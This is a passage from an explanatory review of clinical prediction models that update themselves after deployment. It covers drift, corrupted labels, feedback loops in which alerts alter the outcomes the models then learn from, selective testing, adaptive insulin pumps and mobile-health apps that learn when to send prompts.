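Two hospitals also have different patients, not just the same patients in a different order. Suppose a maker installs identical copies of the one-number system in two hospitals where the true risk is 10%. Each copy's estimate drifts independently, so with a step size of 0.01 the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 3.0 percentage points. At any given moment, there is about a 28% chance that one copy would alert staff to a patient and the other would not, which raises the question of what patients at the two hospitals are owed. A bigger hospital would not have a steadier estimate. With a constant step size, the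 spread of the estimate does not depend on the number of patients, so seeing more of them only makes the estimate fluctuate faster.

Pooling old and new data helps with both problems. A logistic regression refitted on every stored case gives the same result regardless of the order in which the cases arrived. Its sampling error also shrinks as the number of stored cases grows. For example, an average over 10,000 patients with a 10% risk has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. However, old cases still influence the model after conditions have changed, as Williams and colleagues noted at the mixed hospital in Perth.

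### Faulty and corrupted records

Chance errors average out over enough patients, but systematic errors in the records do not. Suppose the true risk is 10%, the system's alerts have not altered any outcomes, and staff wrongly record the event for 2% of the patients who did not have it. The recorded rate is then 11.8%, and the one-number system will drift towards it however small its step. This can happen even if the hospital keeps its records as it always has, because the developer may have trained the original model on carefully checked outcomes, while the updates use routine ones that always contained these errors.

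A temporary fault can have a lasting effect. If a broken link between two computer systems marks 50 patients in a row as having had the event, the estimate climbs from 10% to about 46%. After technicians repair the link, it takes almost 290 more patients, on average, for the estimate to fall back below 12%. The fault is an outside change, but a locked model would not have updated on those 50 false outcomes.

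Guan and colleagues list several kinds of bad input, including noisy or incomplete data, unrepresentative cases and inputs crafted to fool the model. They treat these as causes of sudden failure rather than slow drift, and they focus on the prediction made from the bad input. In a learning system, the same record may also enter the next update and affect patients whose own data are good.

An attacker who cannot touch the software but can add or alter records could also change what the system learns, a tactic that security researchers call data poisoning. If the changes are small, the resulting drift may be hard to tell from the ordinary fluctuations of a system that learns from few cases at a time.

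### Updating a model for type 1 diabetes

Few studies have measured what a series of updates does to individual patients. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, April 2026) did so using four public American datasets. These covered about 11,300 weeks of continuous glucose monitoring in 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model sorted weeks into low and high risk of severe high blood sugar. A high-risk week had more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

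The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date, with each participant in only one batch, and updated the model as the batches came in. After comparing four types of model they chose logistic regression, which was the most stable and performed best overall. They then compared four strategies:

- no retraining after the first batch
- retraining on the latest batch only
- retraining on a random subset of all past data, about as large as one batch
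- retraining from scratch on all past data.

They tested each version on the next batch, as a hospital would experience it, and on a fixed 10% of participants, whom they set aside at the start and scored again after each update. They repeated the second test with different random groups.

Retraining on all past data or a random subset of it gave the best average AUC, 0.64 to 0.65. Retraining on only the latest batch gave 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as not retraining at all (0.59 to 0.62). The random subset did better even though it was about the same size as the latest batch. Batches averaged only about 20 participants, each contributing many similar weeks, while a random subset could draw on everyone seen so far. Retraining on the latest batch probably did worse because it included too few different people.

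Between 0% and 7% of predictions reversed from one update to the next. Reversals were more common in some groups than in others. The table shows the share of participants for whom more than a fifth of predictions reversed between updates, averaged over the datasets.

| Groups compared | Share with unstable predictions |
|---|---|
| Older / younger children | 4.22% / 1.29% |
| Girls / boys | 5.16% / 4.22% |
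| Lower / higher household income | 5.38% / 3.59% |
| Lower / higher caregiver education | 5.11% / 4.44% |

Except for age, the differences are small. One percentage point of the 496 participants is about five people, so the direction of these results deserves more weight than their size.

Bilionis and colleagues also measured how errors differed between groups. One measure was the gap between two groups in sensitivity, which here means the share of high-risk weeks caught. The next table gives this gap in percentage points; smaller is better.

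| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest batch | Random subset | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

The paper reports that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but its averages only partly support this. For age, education and income, that strategy left larger gaps than retraining on all past data, but for sex it left the smallest gap of the four strategies. Compared with not retraining, it widened only the age gap, by one point. The result for not retraining is clearer. It left larger gaps than retraining on all past data in every comparison, so locking the model would not have been the fair choice here.

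The two tests help separate the effects of updating from those of changed data. Researchers find a reversal by comparing two versions of the model on the same week of the same participant's data, so the update must have caused it. But when performance changes from one batch to the next, the new participants may just be easier or harder to predict. Differences between strategies on the same participants come from how the researchers updated the model.

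It is harder to say why the updates changed the model. Each batch brought in new people at a later date, so the updates may have picked up a real trend or only the chance make-up of a small batch. Another of the study's measures shows that chance alone had some effect. The researchers refitted the model many times on random resamples of the same records and checked how often the refitted versions agreed on each prediction. At some stage, agreement was poor for 12.9% of girls and 9.7% of boys, and for 16.9% of children from lower-income households and 13.2% from higher-income ones. Every resample came from the same records, so no change in patients or practice could explain the disagreement. Assigning participants to the six batches at random instead of by date would remove any trend over time, so the reversals that remained would show how many of the actual ones were due to chance.

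## What happens when a system learns from outcomes it helped to cause?

Hospitals use predictions to change care, which can change outcomes. If a learning system warns that a patient is deteriorating and a nurse acts in time, the chart shows an uneventful stay, and the next update trains the system to treat similar patients as safe. The outcome is contaminated because the system's prediction helped prevent what it predicted. Outcomes are also contaminated when a wrong prediction leads to the harm it predicted, or when staff test only the patients the system flags. A locked model affects outcomes in the same ways, but it does not train on them.

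### Retraining on data that the last version shaped

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate because of that estimate, and so makes default more likely. They write repeated retraining as:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

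θₜ stands for the parameters of the version now in use, Z for one case (a patient's findings and recorded outcome), and ℓ for the loss. E is an average over cases, and "arg min" picks the parameters that make this average smallest. In ordinary training, the cases come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θₜ), the distribution that arises while version t is in use. Each new version therefore fits the data that the previous version helped to produce, and then helps to produce different data itself.

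D itself never changes, so installing the same version at two different times would give the same distribution of data. The framework therefore excludes outside change, and any change in the parameters is drift from learning.

Retraining can converge to a version of the model that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a version performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable version if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model's estimate is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower, so retraining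 makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable version is not necessarily a good one. In another of their examples, a higher prediction raises the actual risk. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a group's actual risk is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 70% produces a risk of 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which produces a risk of 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though it produces a risk of about 77%. Its error is lower because the higher prediction makes the outcome more certain, and so easier to predict.

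Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable versions can be far from the version with the lowest error, and they develop methods for finding the lowest-error version directly. That would be a doubtful aim for a clinical system, because if the outcome in the example were death, the version with the lowest error would also be the one with more deaths among these patients.

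### When false alarms become outcomes

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues studied predictions that cause the harm they predict. In their example, a model wrongly labels an intensive-care patient as terminally ill, staff switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital records the death correctly, but from that record the model learns in its next update that patients with these findings die, even though this patient might have survived with treatment. Error amplification is the cycle in which updates reinforce such mistakes.

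The researchers simulated this with MIMIC-IV, a dataset from an intensive care unit in Boston. They used about 31,000 samples, each with 48 clinical and demographic measurements, to predict death within 48 hours. They trained the first version of the model on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated it every year and tested it on the next year's patients, up to 2019. Whenever the current version flagged a patient who had survived, they changed the recorded outcome to death with probability *p*.

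In most experiments *p* was 1, so every false alarm became a death. This is the worst case, as if the software chose the treatment and nobody overruled it. The simulation left missed deaths unchanged, and correct alarms did not save anyone.

The number of corrupted labels follows from the false positive rate, γ, and the number of patients whom the records still show as survivors, N:

corrupted labels = γN / (1 − γ)

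With a false positive rate of 0.2 and 800 recorded survivors, this gives 0.2 × 800 / 0.8 = 200. The 800 are the 80% of would-be survivors whom the model did not flag, so there were 1,000 would-be survivors in all, and the other 200 are recorded as deaths.

Adam and colleagues note that no single false positive rate is safe for every task. If 99% of patients do not have the outcome, a false positive rate of 1% corrupts 0.99% of all labels. Nearly half of the recorded outcomes would then be false alarms, because only 1% of patients have the outcome.

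### Why the measured results can still look good

Suppose the hospital in the example also had 100 patients who would have died whatever staff did, and the model flagged 75 of them. The table compares the model's results with what would have happened without the alerts and with the hospital's records.

| | Without the alerts | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 300 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 75 | 275 |
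| Sensitivity | 75% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 27% | 100% |

The model's false alarms caused two thirds of the deaths, but none of them appear as false alarms in the records. A developer who checked the model against these records would conclude that it was excellent.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) prove that when a learning system's predictions feed back into its data, the gap between predictions and recorded outcomes shrinks towards zero under some conditions, while errors spread without limit under others. Their experiments used synthetic data, so they do not show which result a hospital should expect.

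The AUC can fail to show the problem even when the test outcomes are correct. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) updated a logistic regression 50 times on MIMIC-IV data with feedback from false alarms. They tested it on separate patients whose outcomes the feedback could not alter. The false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising, but the AUC stayed level because the updates raised patients' scores without much changing their order.

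After each update, the researchers reset the alert threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 20%. This failed because they had to set the threshold partly on corrupted outcomes, as a hospital would. Leaving the threshold unchanged made things worse. They had shuffled the records to remove any trend over time, so the rise came from the updates, not from a change in patients.

A second experiment in the 2020 study kept the records in chronological order and used random forests. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. With feedback, the model that was never updated did better. The Perth simulations, in which retraining beat a fixed model, correspond to the case without feedback.

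### What slows error amplification

The choice of alert threshold made a large difference in the 2022 study. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. On MIMIC-IV, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues compared it with a threshold that reduced the rate to 0.09 but slightly lowered the initial F1 score. After 2002, the lower rate gave a better AUC on average for both a small neural network and a deep one. With the lower rate, the deep network also ended with a better F1 score than it did when the threshold was chosen to maximise F1 at every update.

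When the initial false positive rate was 0.1, model size had no clear effect, but at 0.2, networks with several layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. The deepest network's flexibility had made it the better model when labels were clean and data plentiful, but it also let the network fit the corrupted labels more closely. Two standard methods of restraining a network substantially reduced the deterioration: dropout, which switches off random parts of it during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small.

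The effect of frequent updating depended on whether old data was kept. When all data was kept, including the clean original training set, many small updates did no more harm than a few large ones. Frequent updates did much more harm with a sliding window of 5,000 samples. Once the window moved past the original data, every case in it came from the period when the model was already influencing outcomes. In a control run without error amplification, update frequency made no difference.

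The 2020 study tested an update closer to online learning, a single gradient step on the latest batch alone. This raised the false positive rate more than any other method in the comparison. Refitting on the past year's data also caused one of the largest increases, so it made drift from learning worse. Earlier research had recommended refitting this way for the same dataset because it adapted fastest to an outside change, the Boston hospital's change of record system in 2008.

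Adam and colleagues also tried to repair the updates themselves, using a network with four hidden layers and an initial false positive rate of 0.2. These were the main results on MIMIC-IV, from most to least effective:

- Leaving every flagged patient out of the update worked best.
- Reweighting the cases, so that those which conflicted with a clean validation set counted less, came next. It needed the most computation, and without error amplification it did worse than ordinary retraining.
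- A correction for the known false positive rate came third. It cost little, and it discouraged the model from becoming very confident about patients whom the records show as having died.

Leaving out flagged patients also distorts the data. In the worked example, it would remove all 200 corrupted labels, but with them 75 of the 100 deaths. The update would then contain 25 deaths among 825 patients, a rate of 3%, whereas the true rate without the alerts is 9%. The distortion would be smaller if the developer kept older data.

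Methods that search for individual bad labels did poorly. On a credit-risk dataset, none of those tested found the corrupted cases more reliably than random guessing. These labels agree with the model, so they are harder to spot than ordinary data-entry mistakes, which often contradict it.

Human judgement is more promising if it is independent of the model's prediction. Adam and colleagues found that the model deteriorated less when a random half of its false alarms left the outcome unchanged than when they halved the false positive rate by moving the threshold, although the number of corrupted labels was about the same at first. Moving the threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some confident ones. To keep their judgement independent, clinicians would have to give their opinion before seeing the prediction, as in the delirium update described earlier.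 Adam and colleagues consider this practical only for a random fraction of patients.

Even a small share of human labels can limit the bias a model picks up by learning from its own output. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models that retrain on a growing dataset containing both human labels and the models' own labels. If one round of training adds a bias of at most δ, they prove that the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, where m is the number of new human labels per round and k is the number of new model labels. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people, and 10δ if a tenth do. Their experiments used everyday images and text, and the proof requires the mix of inputs to stay the same, so the formula gives no guarantee for a hospital. But it suggests that radiologists could limit the bias by labeling some scans without seeing the model's answer.

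Most clinical alarms are very different from the worst case in these simulations. A false warning of deterioration usually leads to an extra examination, which seldom makes a patient deteriorate. Errors can become labels much more easily if the label records a decision by staff. For example, if a false sepsis alert persuades a doctor to enter a diagnosis of sepsis, and the developer uses that diagnosis as the outcome, the alert is counted as correct even if it harmed no one.

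### When a prevented outcome looks like a low risk

Warning systems are meant to help prevent the events they predict, but each prevented event corrupts the training data. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help. The system flags 70 of them, and staff prevent deterioration in 30% of those, or 21. The records then show 79 deteriorations and 21 uneventful stays, although all 100 patients had been in danger. As in the blood-pressure example, measured sensitivity falls, here from 70% to 62% (49 of 79), and an update trains on 21 misleading examples.

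Adam and colleagues treat this as a different problem from error amplification because the prediction was right. It also shifts the measured results in the opposite direction. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated alerts that led to effective treatment, and the model's measured AUC fell although its true performance had not changed. Such a fall could be mistaken for drift, and they warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

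Retraining on such data can make a system alternate between flagging and not flagging similar patients. Suppose the 70 flagged patients belong to a group of 140 with similar findings, so the group's risk without help is 50%. After staff save 21, the recorded risk is 49 in 140, or 35%. If the alert threshold is 40%, the retrained version no longer flags the group. Staff stop intervening, the risk returns to 50%, and the next version flags the group again, so whether these patients get help depends on which version is in use.

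If staff instead adjust their effort to the score, the system may stabilize. In the next table, staff are assumed to prevent 30% of deteriorations when the predicted risk is 50%, and a proportionally smaller share when the risk is lower.

| Version | Predicted risk | Deteriorations prevented | Risk recorded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Second | 35% | 21% | 39.5% |
| Third | 39.5% | 23.7% | 38.2% |
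| After many updates | 38.5% | 23.1% | 38.5% |

The final version correctly predicts what will happen to patients who get the amount of help staff give at a score of 38.5%. But retraining the system to match the records has made care less effective. Staff now save about 16 of the 70 patients, compared with 21 with the first version.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove this in a general form. They analyse "naive updating", in which a developer fits a new score to the latest data and replaces the old score with it, ignoring the effect the old score had on care. They assume that higher scores lead to stronger interventions and that interventions lower risk. For a patient with given findings, let h(ρ) be the risk that the records will show if the current score is ρ. Each new score is then h of the last one:

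new score = h(old score)

A higher score lowers the recorded risk, so h slopes downward and exactly one score reproduces itself. If the response to the score is mild enough, successive scores swing above and below this value and converge on it. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, they end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at the score that reproduces itself. The scores in the table converge because the slope is −0.3.

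The proof assumes that the population, the causes of the outcome and the response of staff stay the same from one version to the next, and that each new score fits its data perfectly. More data or a better algorithm would therefore not remove the problem. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which the fitting method improves at every update while the score becomes less accurate in use. A hospital that saw the accuracy fall might reject an update even though its fitting method was better.

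A drug that raises the risk of emergency admission illustrates the clinical danger. The first risk score identifies the drug as a risk factor, and doctors take patients off it. A new score trained on patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger, because many of the patients listed as taking it had stopped.

Whether the stable score of 38.5% is wrong depends on its use. Liley and colleagues accept naive updating where a score informs patients about their prospects without guiding treatment, or where only accuracy after treatment matters. But a doctor deciding whom to treat wants to know the risk without treatment, which is still 50% for this group.

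One proposed remedy is to model the effect of treatment explicitly, which requires detailed data on who received it and when. Another is to withhold the score from some patients, which raises safety questions. A third is to keep the old scores and add each new one to them. Staff act on every score in turn, and the newest score estimates the risk that remains after they have acted on the earlier ones. In simple conditions this moves all patients towards the same level of risk, but the cost of the interventions could be unlimited, and in some examples the scores became chaotic.

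Retraining on data from both earlier versions and the latest one can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this converges to a stable version for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. But it cannot create a stable version where none exists. In the example with a 40% threshold, a model that averaged all rounds equally would settle close to 40%, but its alerts would keep switching on and off, flagging the group in about two rounds out of three. Liley and colleagues add that when old and new data disagree, it is hard to tell whether patients have changed or earlier scores have changed their care.

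### Evidence from hospital records

The largest test of these effects on clinical data is *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. They took records of 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and simulated what would have happened if staff had acted on a model's predictions. After retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023). Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a loss means more false alarms.

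Contaminated labels make patients look safer, but they can also raise the false alarm rate. When patients saved by treatment count as survivors, high-risk findings become a weaker sign of death. To catch the same share of deaths, a hospital then has to lower its alert threshold and flag more people who would have survived anyway.

Vaid and colleagues also simulated two models in one hospital. In one scenario, the hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and developers later build a second model to predict death. If the kidney model's alerts save lives, the second model's data are contaminated before it is ever used. In another scenario, the two models run at the same time, and acting on one model's predictions makes the other's out of date. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that Vaid recommended that hospitals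 track which patients machine learning predictions have affected. For a learning system, that record would have to cover every model in the hospital, including the locked ones.

Contamination may have begun before hospitals installed any AI. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (*The early warning paradox*, 2025) note that hospitals have long used simpler early-warning scores based on vital signs. Patients whom staff rescue after such a warning later enter the training data as people who were never in danger. Using records from King's College Hospital in London, the researchers found that haemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age predicted it far better.

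Ellis and colleagues attribute this to treatment. A low haemoglobin level can mean severe bleeding, which doctors can often stop, but they cannot treat old age. A model that learned from these records would direct attention to the oldest patients instead of those quick action could save. The comparison is deliberately simple and does not prove the explanation, since one blood value could predict death poorly for other reasons. But it used real outcomes, unlike the simulations.

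Alerts contaminate the data a system learns from only if staff act on them and the action changes the outcome, which may not happen. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. In both, the alerts changed what clinicians did, but neither trial showed a benefit to patients. In the non-teaching hospitals of one trial, mortality was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. A system that learned from those hospitals might have learned from outcomes that its own alerts had made worse.

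### When staff test only the patients whom the system flags

A prediction can bias the data a system learns from even if it doesn't change anyone's health. Many diagnoses depend on a test. If staff order the test only for patients the system flags, the results will reveal its false alarms but not the cases it missed, because those patients were never tested.

Suppose the one-number system described earlier estimates the risk of a disease in a group whose true risk is 12%, and a hospital orders the test only when the estimate is at least 10%. The estimate starts at 12%, with a step size of 0.01. If the first 19 patients are all free of the disease, which has about a 9% chance of happening, the estimate falls to 9.9% and testing stops. If the system then skips untested patients, its estimate stays at 9.9% permanently. If it counts them as healthy, the estimate falls to about 3.6% over the next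 100 patients.

When an estimate is too high, testing continues and the negative results bring it down, but once an estimate falls below the threshold, testing stops and no new results can raise it. A constant step size keeps the estimates fluctuating, which would otherwise be harmless, but here it could leave more and more groups stuck below the threshold over time.

Doctors also test some unflagged patients whom they suspect are ill, which helps but introduces another bias. Suppose 900 patients are unflagged and 18 of them, or 2%, have the disease. Doctors test the 50 who look most ill and find 10 cases. A system that learns only from tested patients estimates a rate of 20%, ten times the true rate. One that treats all untested patients as healthy estimates 1.1%, about half the true rate.

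Researchers have studied this kind of loop more closely in policing. Adam and colleagues (2020) describe work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on a model that sends officers to areas in proportion to the crime found there. If two areas differ even slightly in their crime rates, and the model counts only the crimes that officers discover, it eventually sends every officer to the area with the higher rate. Adam and colleagues caution that this result does not carry over directly to clinical models, because they use each patient's findings and not just the past rate in a group.

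The risk depends on how a hospital learns the outcome. Hospitals record deaths for everyone in their care, so a model that predicts death in hospital largely avoids the problem, but a model trained on biopsy results or transfers to intensive care does not. Ellis and colleagues point out that if hospitals never send certain groups of patients to intensive care, a model may learn that pattern and perpetuate it.

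### Measuring contamination at a Toronto hospital

The studies that retrained models on contaminated data had to assume how often a prediction changes an outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues in Toronto tried to estimate this from CHARTwatch, a system in daily use that predicts which patients on general medical wards will deteriorate. St. Michael's Hospital introduced it in October 2020. Before deciding whether to retrain it, the team examined 100 consecutive alerts, as described in their 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*.

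They surveyed clinicians as the alerts came in and reviewed the charts afterwards. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Those who agreed were more likely to take further action. The worst case of Adam and colleagues, in which every false alarm takes effect, is therefore implausible for this system.

The retraining was simulated. The team set the "effective intervention rate", the probability that an alert saves a patient who would otherwise have deteriorated, to 10%, 30% and 50%. They judged 10%, with a sensitivity of 70%, closest to what they had observed. At those rates, about 7 of every 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate would be saved and recorded as uneventful, a third of the number in the earlier example. Contamination lowered the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses accumulated.

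This is fairly reassuring for a hospital that retrains a similar model once every few years, but less so for a system that updates every week, because small losses could add up over many more updates. The losses could not keep growing at the same rate, and under Liley and colleagues' assumptions the scores would eventually settle or alternate. The poster does not show how low the AUC would be by then.

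The 10% rate is also uncertain. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a rescued patient without the alert, so the estimate depends on clinicians' opinions and the researchers' reading of the charts. Even if those judgements were perfect, 10 successes in 100 alerts would be compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 18%. The work appears to have come out only as a poster, with no full paper showing how the team turned survey answers into a rate.

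Colacci and colleagues also tested leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate as a remedy, since the alert might have saved them. They report that this may reduce the contamination. However, it removes the genuine false alarms along with the rescued patients. In the group of 140 flagged patients described earlier, only the 49 who deteriorated would remain, so the recorded risk would rise from 35% to 100%, much further from the true 50% than before. Adam and colleagues avoided that particular distortion by leaving out all flagged patients.

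The Toronto results concern prevented outcomes at one hospital. They do not measure how often a false alarm becomes a recorded diagnosis, or how many cases a system misses because nobody tests the patients it doesn't flag. CHARTwatch was not updating itself during the study, so the hospital's data never went through the feedback cycle that the simulations describe.

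## What have systems that already learn in use shown?

The best-documented systems that already learn during use are insulin pumps that adapt to their wearers and phone apps that learn when a reminder helps. For hospital models, the evidence still comes mainly from stored records.

### Insulin pumps that adapt to one person

An automated insulin system links a glucose sensor to a pump through software that sets the dose. Much of what the software does is ordinary feedback control. When glucose rises, the pump gives more insulin, and when glucose falls, it gives less. This changes the dose but not the rule behind it. An invented rule makes the difference clear:

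insulin per hour = b + 0.01 × (glucose − 120)

Here b is the wearer's background insulin need in units per hour, and glucose is in mg/dL. If b is 1.0 and glucose is 160, the pump gives 1.4 units an hour. A locked controller would always give that amount at 160. If the software has since raised b to 1.2, the pump gives 1.6 units an hour at the same reading, and only the change in b counts as learning.

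The iLet Bionic Pancreas, made by Beta Bionics, learns in this sense. The FDA (2023) describes three controllers that run side by side and adapt to the wearer. One supplies the background (basal) dose, one adds corrections, and one covers meals. Together they set a new dose every five minutes. The wearer enters a body weight at the start, then announces each meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller. Control-IQ, the older device the FDA compared it to, needs someone to enter basal rates, a correction factor and an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio.

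The FDA's summary says the iLet's doses are capped at 11.5 units an hour for the basal rate, 3 units for an automatic correction based on the sensor, and 24 units for a meal. These caps limit learning only loosely. For a child who needs a basal rate of 0.5 units an hour, the cap is 23 times the need, so a learned setting could be badly wrong while still well below the cap. Feedback gives closer protection. If the learned dose is too high, glucose falls and the controller can suspend insulin at its next step, although insulin already in the body keeps working.

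Feedback depends on a working sensor. If readings stop, the iLet continues for a limited time with basal doses based on the wearer's past requirements, and the wearer can enter fingerstick readings. An error in what the system has learned would matter more during that time. After 20 minutes without readings, Insulet's adaptive system, the Omnipod 5, instead gives no more than the basal programme entered in advance, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

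The trials of these devices tested the whole product, so it is hard to say what learning contributed. In the iLet trial, researchers randomly assigned 440 adults and children at 16 American sites to 13 weeks of either the device or their usual care, which was injections or another pump. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers would have had to give some participants an iLet that had stopped adapting.

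The main trial of the Omnipod 5 had no comparison group. Its 240 participants used the device for 13 weeks, and the researchers compared the results with those from two weeks of usual treatment.

| Measure | Ages 6–13, usual treatment | Ages 6–13, Omnipod 5 | Ages 14–70, usual treatment | Ages 14–70, Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average HbA1c | 7.67% | 6.99% | 7.16% | 6.78% |
| Average time at 70–180 mg/dL | 52.5% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
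| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.17% |

Glucose control improved in both age groups. Three participants had severe low blood sugar, which the FDA's summary does not attribute to the automated dosing or to a malfunction. One child developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, and the investigators suspected that the pump's infusion site had failed.

The same document shows how a faulty input can cause harm. Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, can make the glucose sensor read too high. The FDA warns people who take it not to use the Omnipod 5 algorithm, because the false readings could lead to too much insulin and severe low blood sugar. This could happen even if a controller only responded to current readings. If it also learned from them, the false readings could raise its estimate of how much insulin the wearer needs,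 and that error would remain after the wearer stopped taking the drug.

Illness and steroid treatment can cause a related problem even when the sensor is accurate, because both can raise insulin needs for a few days. Suppose a wearer's need rises from 20 to 30 units a day for five days, and each day the controller moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards that day's need. This step size is invented. The estimate reaches 26.7 units by the fifth day, and after the need returns to 20, it takes another six days to fall below 22. The illness is an outside change, but the excess after recovery comes from learning. Feedback would offset some of that excess. An average over a 13-week trial would barely reflect those six days.

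Longer records now exist for the Omnipod 5 algorithm, and the FDA (2025) cleared a newer version in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises such clearances, reports that the maker used real-world data with an average follow-up of 568 days to predict results at a new, lower glucose target. That is a separate question from whether the learned doses had drifted. An earlier FDA decision summary covers the algorithm's extension to adults with type 2 diabetes. That extension changed the intended use and needed its own submission, whereas the daily adaptation to each wearer happens within the cleared design.

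### Apps that learn when to send a prompt

A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses an action, records the reward that follows, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards in similar situations. In mobile health, the action is usually a choice between sending a prompt and staying silent. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes Thompson sampling as the most common method in mobile health trials. This method estimates how much a prompt helps in each situation, tracks the uncertainty of that estimate, and sends the prompt with a probability roughly equal to the chance that it helps. The algorithm therefore keeps trying both options when it has little evidence.

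Four American trials differ in the behavior they target. HeartSteps encouraged walking, Oralytics encouraged toothbrushing, MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use, and LowSalt4Life 2 aims to reduce salt intake.

| Trial | Participants | When it can send a prompt | Reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 91 people with high blood pressure, studied for 90 days | Five times a day | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Every night, separately for each person |
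| Oralytics | 79 people at risk of dental disease, 70 days each | Twice a day | Brushing quality, less a penalty for too many prompts | Every week, one model for everyone |
| MiWaves | 122 people aged 18–25, 30 days each | Twice a day | Use of the app and its suggestions | Every day |
| LowSalt4Life 2 | Adults treated for high blood pressure | On arrival at a grocery store or restaurant | Opening the app within 30 minutes | Two and four months after joining |

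HeartSteps kept the probability that its algorithm would send a suggestion between 20% and 80%. With five chances a day, a person who was available each time would get an average of one to four suggestions a day, whatever the algorithm had learned. The lower limit also prevents the algorithm from stopping its tests on any group. Even if it wrongly estimated that suggestions did not help someone, it would still send a few and could correct the estimate.

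Early results were promising in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which compared eight participants' first week, before any suggestions, with later weeks. Seven of them walked more in the half hour after each decision, and the average gain was 125 steps. But the study had no comparison group, and the participants had also begun using a new app, so the gain may not have come from learning.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, tested whether the HeartSteps algorithm had learned anything real. Of the 63 participants with enough data, 18 had one-sided records. The algorithm had forecast a benefit from suggestions on at least 90% of days for 17 of them, and on at most 10% for the other. The researchers then simulated each participant with suggestions having no effect, and reran the algorithm 500 times.

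About a fifth of these simulated trials, in which there was nothing to learn, produced a count more extreme than 18. None produced as many as 17 records in favour of suggestions, so that tilt was probably real. When the 18 records were checked one by one, 13 were unlikely to be due to chance. The algorithm also appeared to have learned that suggestions worked better at times of day when a person's recent step counts had been steady. The designers had expected a person's engagement with the app to matter too, but its apparent effect was no stronger than chance would produce.

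These false patterns resemble the wandering of the one-number system, except that here the algorithm's own random choices partly determine which data it gets. A developer who saw a consistent change in one person's prompts could easily mistake it for successful personalisation. The simulations are limited because they assume that the algorithm's model of step counts has the right form and that the prompts don't affect most of a person's circumstances.

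Oralytics gave a similarly mixed result. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, used the same kind of simulation to examine 16 combinations of circumstances. They highlight three:

- In the evening, for someone who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the algorithm learned that a prompt helped. The evidence for this was stronger than chance would explain.
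- In the morning, for someone who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app, it learned that a prompt did not help. This also appeared to be real.
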